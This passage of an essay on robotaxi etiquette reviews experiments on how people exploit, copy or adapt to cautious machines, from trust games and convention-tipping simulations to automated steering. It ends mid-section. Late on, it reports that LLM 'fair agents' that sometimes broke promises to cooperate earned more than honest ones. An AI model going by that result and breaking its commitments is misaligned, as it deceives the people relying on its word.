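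But people sometimes exploit a machine even when it benefits a human. Participants in the 2025 Jaume I study exploited an agent that acted for a real person. In one of the Karpus replications, people exploited the AI in the Trust game even though it earned money for an institution. An institution is more like a robotaxi company than a passenger, so people may feel little guilt about delaying an empty car even if they know its owner loses money.

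People may also distrust a machine's choices when it acts for someone else. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) covers experiments led by Fabian Dvorak at the University of Konstanz, in which an AI made decisions that affected other people's earnings. People were less trusting, fair and cooperative when they knew about the AI. This is some evidence for distrust, but the AI was a chatbot deciding for somebody else, and people may react differently to a car they have often seen stop.

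### From dollars to seconds

The stakes in the Trust game were higher than in the narrow-gap example, though a common objection to these games is that their stakes are too small. Second players in the Trust game gave up 60 cents by sharing, while the 5 seconds in the narrow-gap example are worth about 3 cents at $20 an hour. If a third of people will give up 60 cents to treat an AI fairly, many should be willing to wait 5 seconds for a robotaxi.

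However, the harm is smaller on the road too. Taking the extra 60 cents cost the partner $1.40, while pushing in front of a robotaxi delays its passenger by about as much time as the driver saves. People may feel less guilty about a 5-second delay than about leaving someone with nothing.

The participants weren't chosen as drivers either. Those in the Karpus experiments were online workers, and those in the GPT-5.2 experiment were mostly undergraduates. Many probably drive, but they had time to read instructions and pass a quiz before choosing between abstract options. A driver at a narrow gap has a second or two to decide and relies more on habit. A driver who pushes in front of a robotaxi may also face disapproval from their own passengers or from someone waiting behind it, which an anonymous player doesn't.

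### Distrust, guilt or impunity

Of the three explanations, reduced guilt fits the laboratory evidence best. It predicts the large gap in the Trust game, where the partner has already cooperated and can't retaliate. It also fits the guilt ratings in the United States and people's more generous treatment of machines that earn money for a person. Its main weakness is that none of these experiments changed people's guilt directly to see whether their choices changed. Some participants may have felt no guilt because they had correctly judged that nobody would be hurt.

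Distrust is the explanation that fits the evidence worst, because people mostly expected machines to cooperate as much as humans and exploited the machines anyway. Distrust may matter more on the road, but there it would tend to make people wait for robotaxis rather than exploit them.

Expecting a machine not to retaliate can't explain why people exploit it in a single meeting, but it could add to the effect of low guilt when they meet the same kind of machine every day. To measure how much it adds, researchers could run a repeated game in which the machine retaliates exactly as often as people do, and tell participants so. If participants still exploited the machine more than a human partner, the expectation of impunity could not be the whole explanation.

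Robotaxi companies could run a similar test on the road, because their cars often drive empty between trips. An empty car and an occupied one run the same software and are equally unlikely to retaliate. If drivers who could see inside pushed in more often when the car was empty, that would suggest they feel some guilt about delaying a passenger.

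## Can a fixed minority of machines change a human convention?

Laboratory games usually pair one person with one machine, and many people take advantage of a machine that cooperates. On the road, people also adjust to one another. If a few people start to drive like the machines, other drivers encounter that behavior more often and have more reason to adopt it, so a small fleet might shift the habits of a whole city.

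Researchers have used fixed minorities to overturn conventions, both in simulations and with groups of people, in games where everyone gains by doing the same thing. Giving way is a different kind of game, in which a fixed minority tends to push people to do the opposite of what it does.

### Agents that never learn

In 2007 Sen and Airiau, in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, proposed a way to simulate how a population settles on a norm with nobody in charge. Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2008), in *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies*, applied it to choosing a side of the road:

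1. The program pairs each agent with another, drawn at random from its neighbourhood.
2. Both choose left or right at the same time, without knowing who their partner is.
3. If they match, each gets 4 points. If they don't, each loses 1.
4. Each agent updates its strategy, so that a side that has paid well becomes more likely next time.
5. The program draws new pairs and repeats the process.

In a population of 225, the agents always ended up on one side, and left and right won about equally often. Fixed-strategy agents, which never learn, can decide which side wins. *Learning agent influence in MAS with complex social networks* (Franks, Griffiths and Anand, 2013) reports that four of them were enough to steer a population of 3,000 (about 0.13%) in Sen and Airiau's original simulations.

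Fixed agents can also make a norm emerge sooner. In *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions*, Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau placed between one and four agents that always drove on the right among the 225. One made no difference to how quickly a norm emerged, two or three sped it up, and four sped it up more.

Such small numbers work because there is no convention to overcome. Both sides of the road are equally good, so a slight early bias can decide which one people adopt. Robotaxis might have this much influence where no custom exists, such as how a pedestrian waves on a car with nobody in it, but drivers already have firm habits about speed and merging.

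Franks, Griffiths and Jhumka (2012) studied a harder problem, in which agents had to agree on a shared vocabulary. They added "influencer agents", with strategies chosen to promote good conventions, and found that a relatively small proportion of them could steer the population. Faulty or malicious agents could spread poor conventions in the same way, so a fleet that follows a bad convention could be as influential as one that follows a good one.

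### Overturning an established convention

In *Destabilising Conventions using Temporary Interventions*, Marchant, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) intervened only after a convention was in place. Each of their 1,000 agents had ten possible actions and could meet only its neighbours in a network.

1. For 5,000 rounds, agents meet in pairs, gaining if they choose the same action and losing if they don't. Each agent learns which action has paid best and usually chooses it, but a quarter of the time it picks an action at random.
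2. The researchers then take the best-connected followers of the leading convention and fix them on the second most popular action.
3. After a set time, they let these agents learn again.
4. They run the simulation to round 10,000 and see which convention has survived.

In networks with a few highly connected hubs and in networks of tight clusters, 40 fixed agents, or 4% of the population, were enough to replace the old convention. Random networks required about 100; with 50, the old convention lost some followers and then held steady.

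The fixed agents also had to stay long enough for the new convention to become a habit that outlasted them, rather than pacing. In the hub networks, the old convention largely recovered if the agents left after 500 rounds, but the new one remained in the lead if they left after 1,000. The clustered networks needed 1,500 rounds.

The 4% figure does not apply to a city's traffic. In a hub network like this one, the best-connected 4% of agents hold about a fifth of all the connections, so an ordinary agent meets them far more often than it would meet a random 4%. Robotaxis have a little of this advantage. They are on the road most of the day while private cars are mostly parked, so a fleet's share of encounters will be larger than its share of vehicles. But the fleet has no hubs from which to reach everyone.

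The simulated convention was also weak. Because agents chose at random a quarter of the time, two followers of the same convention failed to match in about 40% of their meetings. Human drivers follow their conventions much more reliably, so a minority would need to be larger, or stay longer, to change them.

### The 25% tipping point

Damon Centola and colleagues tested committed minorities in groups of people in an experiment published in 2018. Research Live's *Tip the balance* describes the procedure. Pairs of participants looked at a picture of a face and simultaneously proposed names for the person in it. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. They then saw each other's choice and moved on to new partners. Soon the whole group was using one name.

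The researchers then added people who always used a different name. Groups switched to the new name when these committed members made up about 25% of the group, while smaller minorities generally failed. Other estimates of the tipping point mostly fall between 20% and 30%, according to Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping and Convergence*. They also cite 2025 work by Ashery and colleagues, who found that groups of AI language models form their own conventions, which committed minorities can also overturn.

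Shymanski and colleagues built a model in which the committed minority almost always won in the end. Ordinary agents stay in one place and start with the old convention. At every step, each one counts the conventions its neighbours are using now and used over the last few steps, then adopts the more common one, or keeps its own if there is a tie. Committed agents never change their convention, but they occasionally swap places with a neighbour.

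When the committed agents could not move, they needed to be about 25% of the population. With even a little movement, about 2.5% was enough. Longer memories slowed the change, and doubling the committed share made the change nearly three times as fast.

Robotaxis do move around, but the result depends on each agent having few neighbours. With four neighbours and a committed share of 5%, the chance that at least three are committed is about 1 in 2,000. Over thousands of steps, this is bound to happen to many agents, and those who switch then influence their own neighbours. At the same share, a commuter who judges by the last 100 cars will almost never see a majority of robotaxis. The simulated agents also have no preferences, so they would adopt a convention of driving slowly as readily as one of driving fast.

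### When it pays to switch

Preferences come in once each convention has a value. Suppose matching a partner on convention A is worth *a*, matching on convention B is worth *b*, and failing to match is worth nothing. If a share *s* of partners use A, then using A brings *sa* on average and using B brings (1 − *s*)*b*. Switching to A pays when

*sa* > (1 − *s*)*b*, or *s* > *b*/(*a* + *b*)

If the two conventions are equally good, the threshold is 50%. If A is three times as valuable as B, it falls to 25%, and if B is three times as valuable as A, it rises to 75%. A minority can therefore change a convention more easily if the one it promotes is better for people.

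The formula gives 50% for the naming experiment, because the names were equally good, but a minority of 25% succeeded. This is probably because people go by their recent partners and don't know how much of the whole group uses each name. Suppose someone uses whichever name at least three of their last five partners used. If 25% of the group is committed to the new name, this person will see a majority for it about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time if only 10% is committed. Everyone who switches makes the new name more common for the others, so at 25% the first switches can lead to more.

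The formula also assumes that people treat all partners alike. They had to in the simulations and the naming game, because they did not know who was committed. But a driver who recognises robotaxis can treat them differently and still follow the old convention with people, so even a large number of robotaxis gives that driver no reason to change how they treat people.

### Why a fixed minority fails at giving way

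At a narrow gap, a driver gains by doing the opposite of what the other driver does. With the delays used earlier, going and waiting are equally good for a driver when 0.5% of the people they meet go. If fewer go, going first is better and more drivers try it, while if more go, waiting is better. Without a rule about who has priority, the share of drivers who go should therefore settle at about 0.5%.

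Now let a share *x* of the traffic consist of machines that always wait and look like any other car. If people go at rate *p*, the chance that a random partner goes is (1 − *x*)*p*. Drivers are again indifferent when this equals 0.5%, so

*p* = 0.5% / (1 − *x*)

| Share of machines | How often people go | How often a random partner goes | A person's risk of a clash per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
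| **0%** | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1 in 40,000 |
| **50%** | 1% | 0.5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| **90%** | 5% | 0.5% | 1 in 4,000 |

People exactly offset the machines' restraint. When half the cars are machines that always wait, human drivers go twice as often. The total number of clashes stays the same, but they all happen between human drivers, so each person's risk goes up.

People don't even gain time on average unless machines make up more than 99.5% of traffic. Up to that share, they lose 5 seconds by waiting and an expected 5 seconds by going. Above it, they save time because fewer than 0.5% of partners would go, even if every person always went first.

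A clear priority rule, such as letting the first car to arrive go first, prevents much of this, because ignoring the rule would be advantageous only if hidden machines made up more than 99.5% of the cars. The offsetting result therefore applies when it isn't obvious whose turn it is.

Drivers who can recognise the machines, as they can today's robotaxis, go first when they meet one and treat other people as before, so the machines' caution does not spread to human drivers.

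A fixed minority could still help to establish a rule about who goes. *Hierarchical Heuristic Learning towards Efficient Norm Emergence* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) describes two cars that reach a junction from neighbouring roads. Each driver gets 1 point if one goes and the other waits, and loses 1 if they do the same thing. One possible norm is to wait for the car on the left, but waiting for the car on the right would work equally well. Choosing between these two rules is a coordination game, so the 50% threshold applies.

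A machine that always waits promotes neither rule, because drivers do best against it by going every time, whichever side they come from. To promote a rule, the machine has to go when the rule gives it priority. This argument for the third view doesn't depend on punishing anyone.

### People took the road the machines avoided

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested how people respond to predictable machines in another game where players do better by choosing what others don't. Twenty players chose between two identical roads in each of 40 rounds. A road took 20 minutes plus 4 minutes for each player on it, so an even split meant 60 minutes for everyone. After each round, a message named the road that had been less crowded and warned that many drivers were expected to switch to it.

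Twenty-four of the groups included 5, 10 or 15 AI players running a small GPT model. The people knew that some players were AI, but not how many or which ones. They earned a larger bonus if their average trip was shorter.

The agents almost never took the recommended road, apparently because they expected everyone else to rush there. In groups without AI, people took it about half the time. In mixed groups, people took it more often when there were more agents.

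| AI agents among 20 players | People taking the recommended road | Average trip, people | Average trip, AI agents | Average trip, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 51% | 61.8 min | – | 61.8 min |
| **5** | 65% | 61.3 min | 61.2 min | 61.3 min |
| **10** | 83% | 57.2 min | 66.5 min | 61.9 min |
| **15** | 91% | 43.5 min | 80.2 min | 71.0 min |

This fits the offsetting argument well. With 5 or 10 agents, people made up for the imbalance, and the average trip was about as short as in all-human groups. With 15 agents, the five people could not balance the roads even if they all chose the emptier one. They still came close to the best available split, which would have given them 40-minute trips and the agents 80-minute ones.

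People learned this during the game. In the groups with 15 agents, people took the recommended road 62% of the time in rounds 2 to 5 and 95% of the time in the last ten rounds. They did not need to know much about the machines. When asked afterwards what percentage of the group had been AI, they guessed 63% on average when the true figure was 25%, and 69% when it was 75%. Across the mixed groups, people switched roads 73% of the time after a slow trip and 22% after a fast one, which is enough to find the emptier road without understanding how the agents behave.

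People who took the emptier road weren't exploiting the agents, though, because each person who left the crowded road shortened the agents' trips too. A driver who pushes in front of a robotaxi, by contrast, delays it. The agents acted as they did because they kept misjudging what the others would do for 40 rounds, not out of courtesy. The experiment shows that people adapt to a predictable minority by doing the opposite when that benefits them. It can't show whether they would hold back if their gain harmed the machine.

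The comparison between groups with different numbers of agents is less reliable than the evidence of learning within each group. Ezaki and colleagues note that the number of agents in a group was linked to the order in which they recruited people, so the groups may have differed in other ways. How strongly the agents avoid the recommended road depends on the model. In all-AI groups, models from two other companies also avoided it, but less completely. One newer GPT model avoided it even without the warning.

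### Helping everyone or only those who help

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gives a higher payoff than cooperating, whatever share of partners cooperate. A fixed minority can therefore spread cooperation only if people copy it regardless of payoff, or if it treats cooperators better than defectors. Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma*, compared these two possibilities in a simulated population. Their "Samaritan" AI helps everyone. Their "Discriminatory" AI helps only cooperators, whom it can identify in a single round because the model lets it recognise a partner's intentions.

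An earlier version of the study, Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, sets out the mathematics. Cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the partner *b*. From time to time, a simulated person compares their own average payoff with someone else's and may copy that player's behaviour. The chance of copying is

1 / (1 + e^(−*β* × difference in payoff))

where *β* measures how much payoffs matter. When *β* is zero, people copy at random. When it is large, they nearly always copy whoever is doing better.

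With Samaritans, a cooperator always earns *c* less than a defector, however many Samaritans there are. Discriminatory machines change this. If they make up a share *α* of the population, a cooperator's advantage over a defector is

*αb* − *c*

so cooperation pays once *α* is above *c*/*b*. If the benefit is three times the cost, the threshold is one-third.

The table uses their equations to show the share of people who end up cooperating in a very large population where the benefit is three times the cost. The first column gives the chance that a cooperator copies a defector who earns *c* more.

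| Chance of copying the better-off defector | 20% Samaritan | 20% Discriminatory | 40% Samaritan | 40% Discriminatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **52%** | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| **62%** | 39% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| **73%** | 15% | 0% | 39% | 100% |
| **88%** | 4% | 0% | 10% | 100% |

Samaritans do well when people pay little attention to payoffs, while Discriminatory machines do well when people pay close attention and there are enough machines to pass the threshold. Zimmaro and colleagues likewise conclude that Samaritans promote more cooperation in slow-moving societies, and that Discriminatory AI does so only in fast-moving ones.

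However, much of the Samaritans' success depends on the model's assumption that people can copy them but never Discriminatory machines, even though Discriminatory machines also cooperate with everyone who cooperates. Samaritans therefore always give people a cooperative example to copy, while the other machines influence people only through payoffs. If people copied both, the Samaritans would lose much of their advantage.

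Zimmaro and colleagues also found that when people can tell machines from humans, they cooperate more if they ignore how well the machines are doing. For example, a robotaxi that lets every car merge will usually have a slower trip than a driver who pushes in. People who compare trip times will copy the driver, though those who admire the way the robotaxi drives might still copy it.

### People who always cooperate

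Results for unconditional cooperators also differ across experiments with human participants. In 1965, Shure, Meeker and Hansford had people bargain with a "pacifist" partner who kept cooperating and refused to retaliate. Most participants took advantage of this partner, including some who had not planned to.

In four studies of groups, Weber and Murnighan (2008) found almost the opposite. A member who contributed every time led the others to contribute more, and generally didn't lose by it. Weber and Murnighan suggest that the others took this behaviour as a sign of what was normal in the group.

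Suri and Watts (2011) studied how far such influence spreads. They arranged 24 players in a network, each sharing a common pot with their neighbours, and had some artificial players always contribute the full amount. People next to these players gave more, but the effect did not reach the neighbours' neighbours. Artificial players who gave nothing lowered contributions just as strongly.

The difference between the pacifist and the consistent contributor may be who is harmed when someone exploits them. Exploiting a pacifist harms only that partner. In a group, holding back hurts every member, so nobody can take advantage of the consistent contributor without also hurting the others. Pushing in front of a robotaxi is more like exploiting the pacifist, because the driver can single out the machine and still be polite to everyone else.

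People may also be less likely to follow a machine's example than a person's. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people who knew they were dealing with machines cooperated significantly less with agents that always cooperated than with other people.

### Speed, crossings and merges

Keeping to the speed limit is more like a coordination game than the other habits robotaxis might change, because drivers who keep pace with traffic avoid being tailgated and honked at. But many drivers also want to arrive sooner. If a driver values matching fast traffic twice as much as matching slow traffic, two-thirds of the other cars would have to keep to the limit before that driver chose to.

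Pacing could make that easier to reach. In the Adelaide simulation by Searson and colleagues, a minority of cars with speed limiters slowed all the traffic to near the limit. Newcomers unaware of the limiters might reasonably have concluded that people on that road don't speed. Regular drivers would know what was slowing everyone down, so would be less likely to change their habits.

Stopping for pedestrians is a game of chicken in which the car always has the same role, so a robotaxi that always stops is consistent with a rule that cars wait for pedestrians. If pedestrians can't tell robotaxis from human-driven cars, stepping out becomes the better choice once there are enough robotaxis. Fewer are needed where human drivers already stop more often.

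Once pedestrians start stepping out, human drivers have to stop too, so in this case bolder pedestrians could make drivers more considerate. The transition would be dangerous, because some people would step out in front of drivers who did not expect it. Pedestrians who recognise robotaxis can avoid that risk by stepping out only in front of them, but then human drivers have no new reason to stop.

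Drivers at a merge sometimes need a space and sometimes are asked to give one. A robotaxi that lets in every merging car resembles the Samaritan AI, and drivers can benefit from it without changing how they treat anyone else. A robotaxi that lets in one car and then takes its own turn follows the alternating rule that many human drivers use. It doesn't have to recognise drivers or remember what they did last time, because it closes the gap before a second car can follow the first.

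## Does automated collision avoidance weaken courtesy between people?

Drivers take turns at a merge or a narrow gap partly out of courtesy and partly because they will crash if nobody gives way. Some cars now brake or swerve automatically to avoid a collision. A driver who relies on this has less reason to think about what the other driver wants. Cautious machines could change how people treat one another, even on streets without robotaxis.

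### Robot cars on a single lane

Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, tested this with 150 pairs of people in the United States, who drove small robot cars over the internet. Each pair's cars started at opposite ends of a model road wide enough for only one car, and each driver watched through a camera on their own car. Drivers could leave the road to let the other car pass, but this cut their speed by 75%. The bonus for each round started at $1.50 and fell steadily until the driver reached the far end. Anyone who crashed or took more than 30 seconds got nothing. Partners stayed together for 10 rounds, so they could return a favour or refuse to.

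Under manual control, drivers got a warning when the cars came close and had to avoid a collision themselves. With automatic braking, the car also stopped once at a fixed distance, and the driver then decided what to do. With automatic steering, the car swerved off the road at the last moment if the driver had not. Some pairs had both aids. Partners always had the same equipment and knew it. Half the pairs could also send two ready-made messages, "Go ahead" and "Thank you!" Each of the eight combinations of equipment and messaging had 15 pairs, and another 30 pairs had equipment that changed halfway through.

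### How automatic steering changes the game

Let *b* be the value of a clear run down the road, *c* the loss from swerving off it, and *c*\* the loss when both drivers go straight and the cars swerve automatically. The table shows the payoff for one driver.

| | Other goes straight | Other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Go straight, manual control** | 0 | *b* |
| **Go straight, automatic steering** | *b* − *c*\* | *b* |
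| **Swerve** | *b* − *c* | *b* − *c* |

Suppose *b* is 100 cents, *c* is 40 and *c*\* is 30. Under manual control, this is a chicken game. Going straight earns 100 cents if the other driver swerves and nothing if they don't, while swerving always earns 60. With automatic steering, going straight earns 70 cents even if the other driver does the same, so it is better than swerving whatever the other driver does, as defecting is in the prisoner's dilemma. This holds whenever *c*\* is smaller than *c*.

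The new game is a prisoner's dilemma, as Shirado and colleagues call it, only if cooperating means taking turns. Drivers who both swerve get 60 cents each, less than the 70 they get by both going straight. Taking turns gives them 100 and 60 in alternate rounds, an average of 80. In general, taking turns brings an average of *b* − *c*/2 a round, so it is better than both going straight only if *c*\* is more than half of *c*.

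When the researchers combined the two aids, the cars first stopped and then left the road at reduced speed, which made *c*\* larger than *c*. Swerving was again the better choice when the other person went straight, as in the game of chicken, but a head-on crash was no longer possible.

### Who gave way

The first column of results shows how often one driver gave way while the other stayed on the road, in pairs without messages. The other columns show how often this was part of a sequence in which the partners took turns.

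| | One side gave way | Took turns, no messages | Took turns, messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manual control** | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| **Automatic braking** | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| **Automatic steering** | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| **Both aids** | Similar to braking alone | 5.3% | 5.3% |

When people drove manually and couldn't send messages, the cars crashed in 10.7% of rounds, and in most of the remaining rounds both drivers swerved and nobody used the road. Automatic braking significantly increased the share of rounds in which one side gave way, probably because it gave people time to see what the other driver was doing. It did not significantly reduce crashes.

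Giving way is not always courtesy, though. With automatic braking and no messages, only 7.3% of rounds were part of turn-taking, so often one driver gave way and the other did not return the favor. Some of those who gave way may have been generous, but others may just have backed down. Turn-taking is better evidence of courtesy, and it became common only when people could also send messages.

Automatic steering reduced crashes, but drivers almost stopped giving way to each other. They approached each other faster, and without messages they left the swerving to the car 88% of the time. Drivers who swerved themselves often did so too late for the other driver to benefit. People also sent fewer messages. They sent at least one 42% of the time under manual control and 15% of the time with automatic steering, and often the cars had passed each other before the message could appear.

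The researchers also report that automatic steering made people more selfish. They measured concern for others with an angle that Schwarting and colleagues had applied to merging drivers, and found purely self-interested driving 13.6% of the time under manual control and 79.3% with automatic steering. But they did not credit drivers with helping the other car when the machine swerved for them. Without messages, drivers left the swerving to the car in 88.3% of cases and counted as purely self-interested in 88.0%. With messages, the figures were 71.0% and 70.7%. The selfishness result therefore seems to be mostly another measure of how often people let the car steer.

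### What people lost

People with automatic steering finished 2.5 seconds sooner on average and earned 12.5 cents more a round than those with manual control. They even earned more than pairs who took turns in other conditions, so either *c*\* was less than half of *c* or the turn-takers lost time working out who should go. If *c*\* was that low, there was no dilemma, because both drivers did best by going straight and letting the cars swerve.

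Shirado and colleagues nevertheless think that people lost something they valued. Their better evidence is a satisfaction survey, in which people were happier with partners who gave way to them, regardless of how much they earned, while earning more did not make them any happier with their partners. The researchers also compare earnings. Among pairs with messages, drivers earned 55.8 cents a round under manual control and 65.4 with automatic steering, which the researchers describe as a 14.7% surcharge that manual drivers paid for the chance to take turns. This is weaker evidence because the researchers assigned the equipment, so nobody chose to pay the surcharge.

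### Incentives or habits

Automatic steering may have ended turn-taking simply because people no longer needed to take turns. Pairs with both aids help test this explanation, because they could still earn the most by taking turns. Without messages, they gave way about as often as pairs with braking alone, which suggests that incentives explain much of the drop under automatic steering. But messages did not help them take turns. With messages, they took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, compared with 24.7% for manual pairs.

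People may have been less interested in reaching an agreement because they knew they couldn't crash head-on. They used the messages only 17.7% of the time. The comparison is rough because each figure comes from 15 pairs. The 24.7% represents 37 rounds, which could all have come from as few as four pairs.

The supplementary experiment tested whether people's driving habits persist after automatic steering is removed. All 30 pairs could send messages. Half drove manually for five rounds and then got automatic steering, and half started with automatic steering and then lost it. The researchers told both partners about the change. When automatic steering came on, people quickly stopped giving way. When it went off, they did not start giving way significantly more often than expected had it stayed on. Their speed and use of messages did not change significantly either.

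Shirado and colleagues conclude that self-centred driving persists after drivers lose the aid. If so, people would have learned a lasting habit from a safety system, but a less considerate one than supporters of cautious machines hope for. The evidence is thin. Only 15 pairs lost the aid, and they drove just five rounds without it, so the experiment could have missed a real recovery. These pairs had also never practised taking turns with each other. Comparing their last five rounds with the first five of pairs who drove manually from the start would show whether they behaved worse than beginners.

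### Real and virtual cars

A follow-up study, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), tested whether courtesy also depends on knowing that the cars are real. The experiment had 240 participants, in pairs. Half drove robot cars on the model road, and half drove virtual cars on a computer-generated copy of it. Within each half, the researchers varied whether the cars had automatic steering and whether the drivers could send messages. The table shows the results without automatic steering.

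| | Virtual cars | Real cars |
|---|---|---|
| **Crashed, no messages** | 18.7% | 11.3% |
| **Crashed, messages** | 22.7% | 10.7% |
| **Took turns, no messages** | 15.3% | 4.7% |
| **Took turns, messages** | 17.3% | 24.7% |

People crashed real cars less often than virtual ones, and messages increased turn-taking much more with the real cars. With automatic steering, nobody took turns in any version. One participant who had the aid wrote, "I wasn't really concerned about the other driver". Some participants without the aid described themselves and their partner as "we".

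This is less of a replication than it seems. The turn-taking rates for real cars are almost the same as in 2023, including an identical 24.7% with messages, and the paper does not say whether it reuses data from earlier sessions. Only the virtual half is clearly new, and it shows that automatic steering also stops people taking turns on a screen, where they otherwise did so in 15–17% of rounds.

In the slides *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI*, Shirado (2025) calls this pattern "AI-powered individualism", in which the cars get past each other smoothly even though their drivers have no wish to coordinate. As a remedy, Shirado proposes "relational AI", which supports the relationship between people instead of helping each person separately. In one test of the idea, a language model suggested chat messages based on both partners' survey answers, and the pair then played a prisoner's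 dilemma. A relational driving aid might tell a driver that the other driver gave way last time.

### Programming a car in advance

Other experiments suggest that acting through a machine can make people more considerate. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch (2019) found that people cooperated more when they programmed an automated vehicle than when they drove themselves. Carne reports in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* that 1,225 volunteers took part in the five experiments.

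Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans played a form of prisoner's dilemma in groups of four. When their car stopped, they could turn on the air conditioning for their own comfort or leave it off to benefit everyone. Half decided in the moment, and half programmed the car's choice beforehand. Over 10 rounds, those who programmed the car left the air conditioning off significantly more often, regardless of how selfish they said they were.

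The researchers think that planning ahead makes small immediate rewards less tempting, and their second experiment supported this. In the third, people remained more cooperative even when they could reprogram the car during the game. In the fourth, they adjusted their programs to how others behaved. The same effect appeared in the fifth, which used an abstract game with no cars. In *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), Gratch told the USC Institute for Creative Technologies that the team had expected machine representatives to make people more selfish.

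Two later studies had similar results. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when people let artificial agents play for them, though the benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* found that Chinese participants also cooperated more when they programmed their vehicles in advance. When the system had default settings that people could change, more cooperative defaults led to more cooperative final choices. A manufacturer could therefore encourage courtesy by making it the default while still letting owners change the setting.

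### Leaving the choice to people

These results are compatible with the robot-car experiments because the machines did different jobs. The programmed vehicles carried out people's choices about how to treat others. People made those choices earlier and with more time to think, but the consequences stayed the same. Automatic braking also gave people a few seconds and left them to settle who would go. Automatic steering made the last-moment decision for them and removed the penalty for ignoring the other driver.

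Shirado and colleagues draw a similar distinction between aids that support human decisions and aids that replace them. The distinction is useful to designers, but their experiment can't fully separate the effect of losing the choice from the effect of losing the penalty, because automatic steering removed both. Testing an aid that swerved for the driver but imposed the same penalty as a crash would separate them. If people then took turns again, the missing penalty would have been the main reason they stopped.

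The model road also had open ground beside it, so two cars could always swerve past each other. At a narrow gap between parked cars there is no room to swerve, so an automatic system can only brake, and the drivers still have to decide who goes first. The more encouraging results for automatic braking are probably a better guide to that situation.

### From driving aids to robotaxis

Both cars in the robot-car experiments had human drivers, and the machines only assisted them. The results therefore bear on spillover, meaning whether machine caution changes how people treat each other. They are not direct evidence of how people treat independent cautious agents such as robotaxis.

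Robotaxis will probably cause less spillover than automatic steering. Automatic steering in a driver's own car is there in every encounter, whereas drivers who share the road with robotaxis still regularly meet people who may not stop.

The experiment that switched off the steering aid is the closest test so far of whether habits formed with automation carry over to other encounters, which would make moral hazard dangerous. But the drivers kept the same partner throughout, so they may have been continuing a pattern with that person rather than showing a general habit. A better test would have people meet a cautious automated car for several rounds and then a new human partner. Researchers could compare them with people who had met only human drivers and see which group gave way more often.

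## Do machines that give way less fare better?

Supporters of firmer machines predict that people will treat a car better if it sometimes takes its turn instead of giving way. Two experiments test versions of this idea, one with language models and one with simulated cars. Waymo's shift to more assertive driving in San Francisco is a much bigger trial, though nobody set it up to measure how other people would react.

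### Helpful agents and fair agents

In the experiment behind *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, 1,152 people played several rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Before choosing, partners exchanged messages twice and could make non-binding promises to cooperate. Participants knew whether their partners were people or machines.

The machines ran on language models, and the researchers gave each machine one of three characters. Cooperative agents aimed to help their human partner. Selfish agents pursued only their own earnings. Fair agents balanced their own interest against the joint interest, giving slightly more weight to their own.

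The last column of the table uses the reported effect sizes to estimate roughly how likely it is that a random person who played with other people cooperated more often than a random person who played with machines. A value of 50% would mean no difference.

| Partner | Partner's behaviour | Chance that someone playing with people cooperated more |
|---|---|---|
| **Fair agent** | Usually cooperated, occasionally broke a promise | No significant difference |
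| **Cooperative agent** | Almost always cooperated and kept its promises | 64% |
| **Selfish agent** | Usually defected, often after promising not to | 75% |

Fair agents also earned more than cooperative ones. Their partners cooperated more often, and whenever a fair agent defected, it got more than it would have by cooperating.

The researchers attribute this to a norm that the fair agents established. After the game, participants could earn a bonus by guessing how often others in their group had cooperated. Those who had played with fair agents gave the highest guesses, higher even than those who had played with other people. In groups with cooperative agents, guesses split because some participants expected others to return the agents' cooperation and some expected them to exploit it. Participants' guesses predicted their own cooperation better than anything else the researchers asked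 about. Bicchieri calls such beliefs empirical expectations, which are only one of the two kinds of expectation a social norm needs. Participants may also have assumed that others had behaved as they did.

Participants rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy, likable and fair than human partners but still took advantage of them.

The researchers also fitted a curve relating how often agents broke promises to how often people cooperated with them. By their coefficients, cooperation peaks when an agent breaks about 18% of its promises, but the gain is small. If half of people cooperated with an agent that never broke a promise, about 56% would cooperate at the peak, and about 30% with an agent that nearly always broke its promises. The curve mostly compares the three characters with one another, so it can't show that breaking promises increases cooperation. The characters also wrote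 different messages, and an agent that introduces itself as a helper may invite people to treat it as one. Testing an agent that talked like the fair ones but never defected would show how much the messages mattered.

Partners changed every round, so no agent could punish the person who had cheated it, and tit for tat does not explain the fair agents' success. But each participant repeatedly met the same kind of agent and could learn how it behaved, much as a driver can learn how a fleet of self-driving cars behaves. On the road, the equivalent of the fair agent is a car that sometimes declines to wait. A car that signalled it would wait and then went could kill someone.

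### A car that responds to the driver

In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025) put 50 drivers from New York City in a virtual-reality simulator. Each driver came to a junction 12 times. Both roads had yield signs, and an automated car matched the driver's speed so that the two arrived at about the same time.

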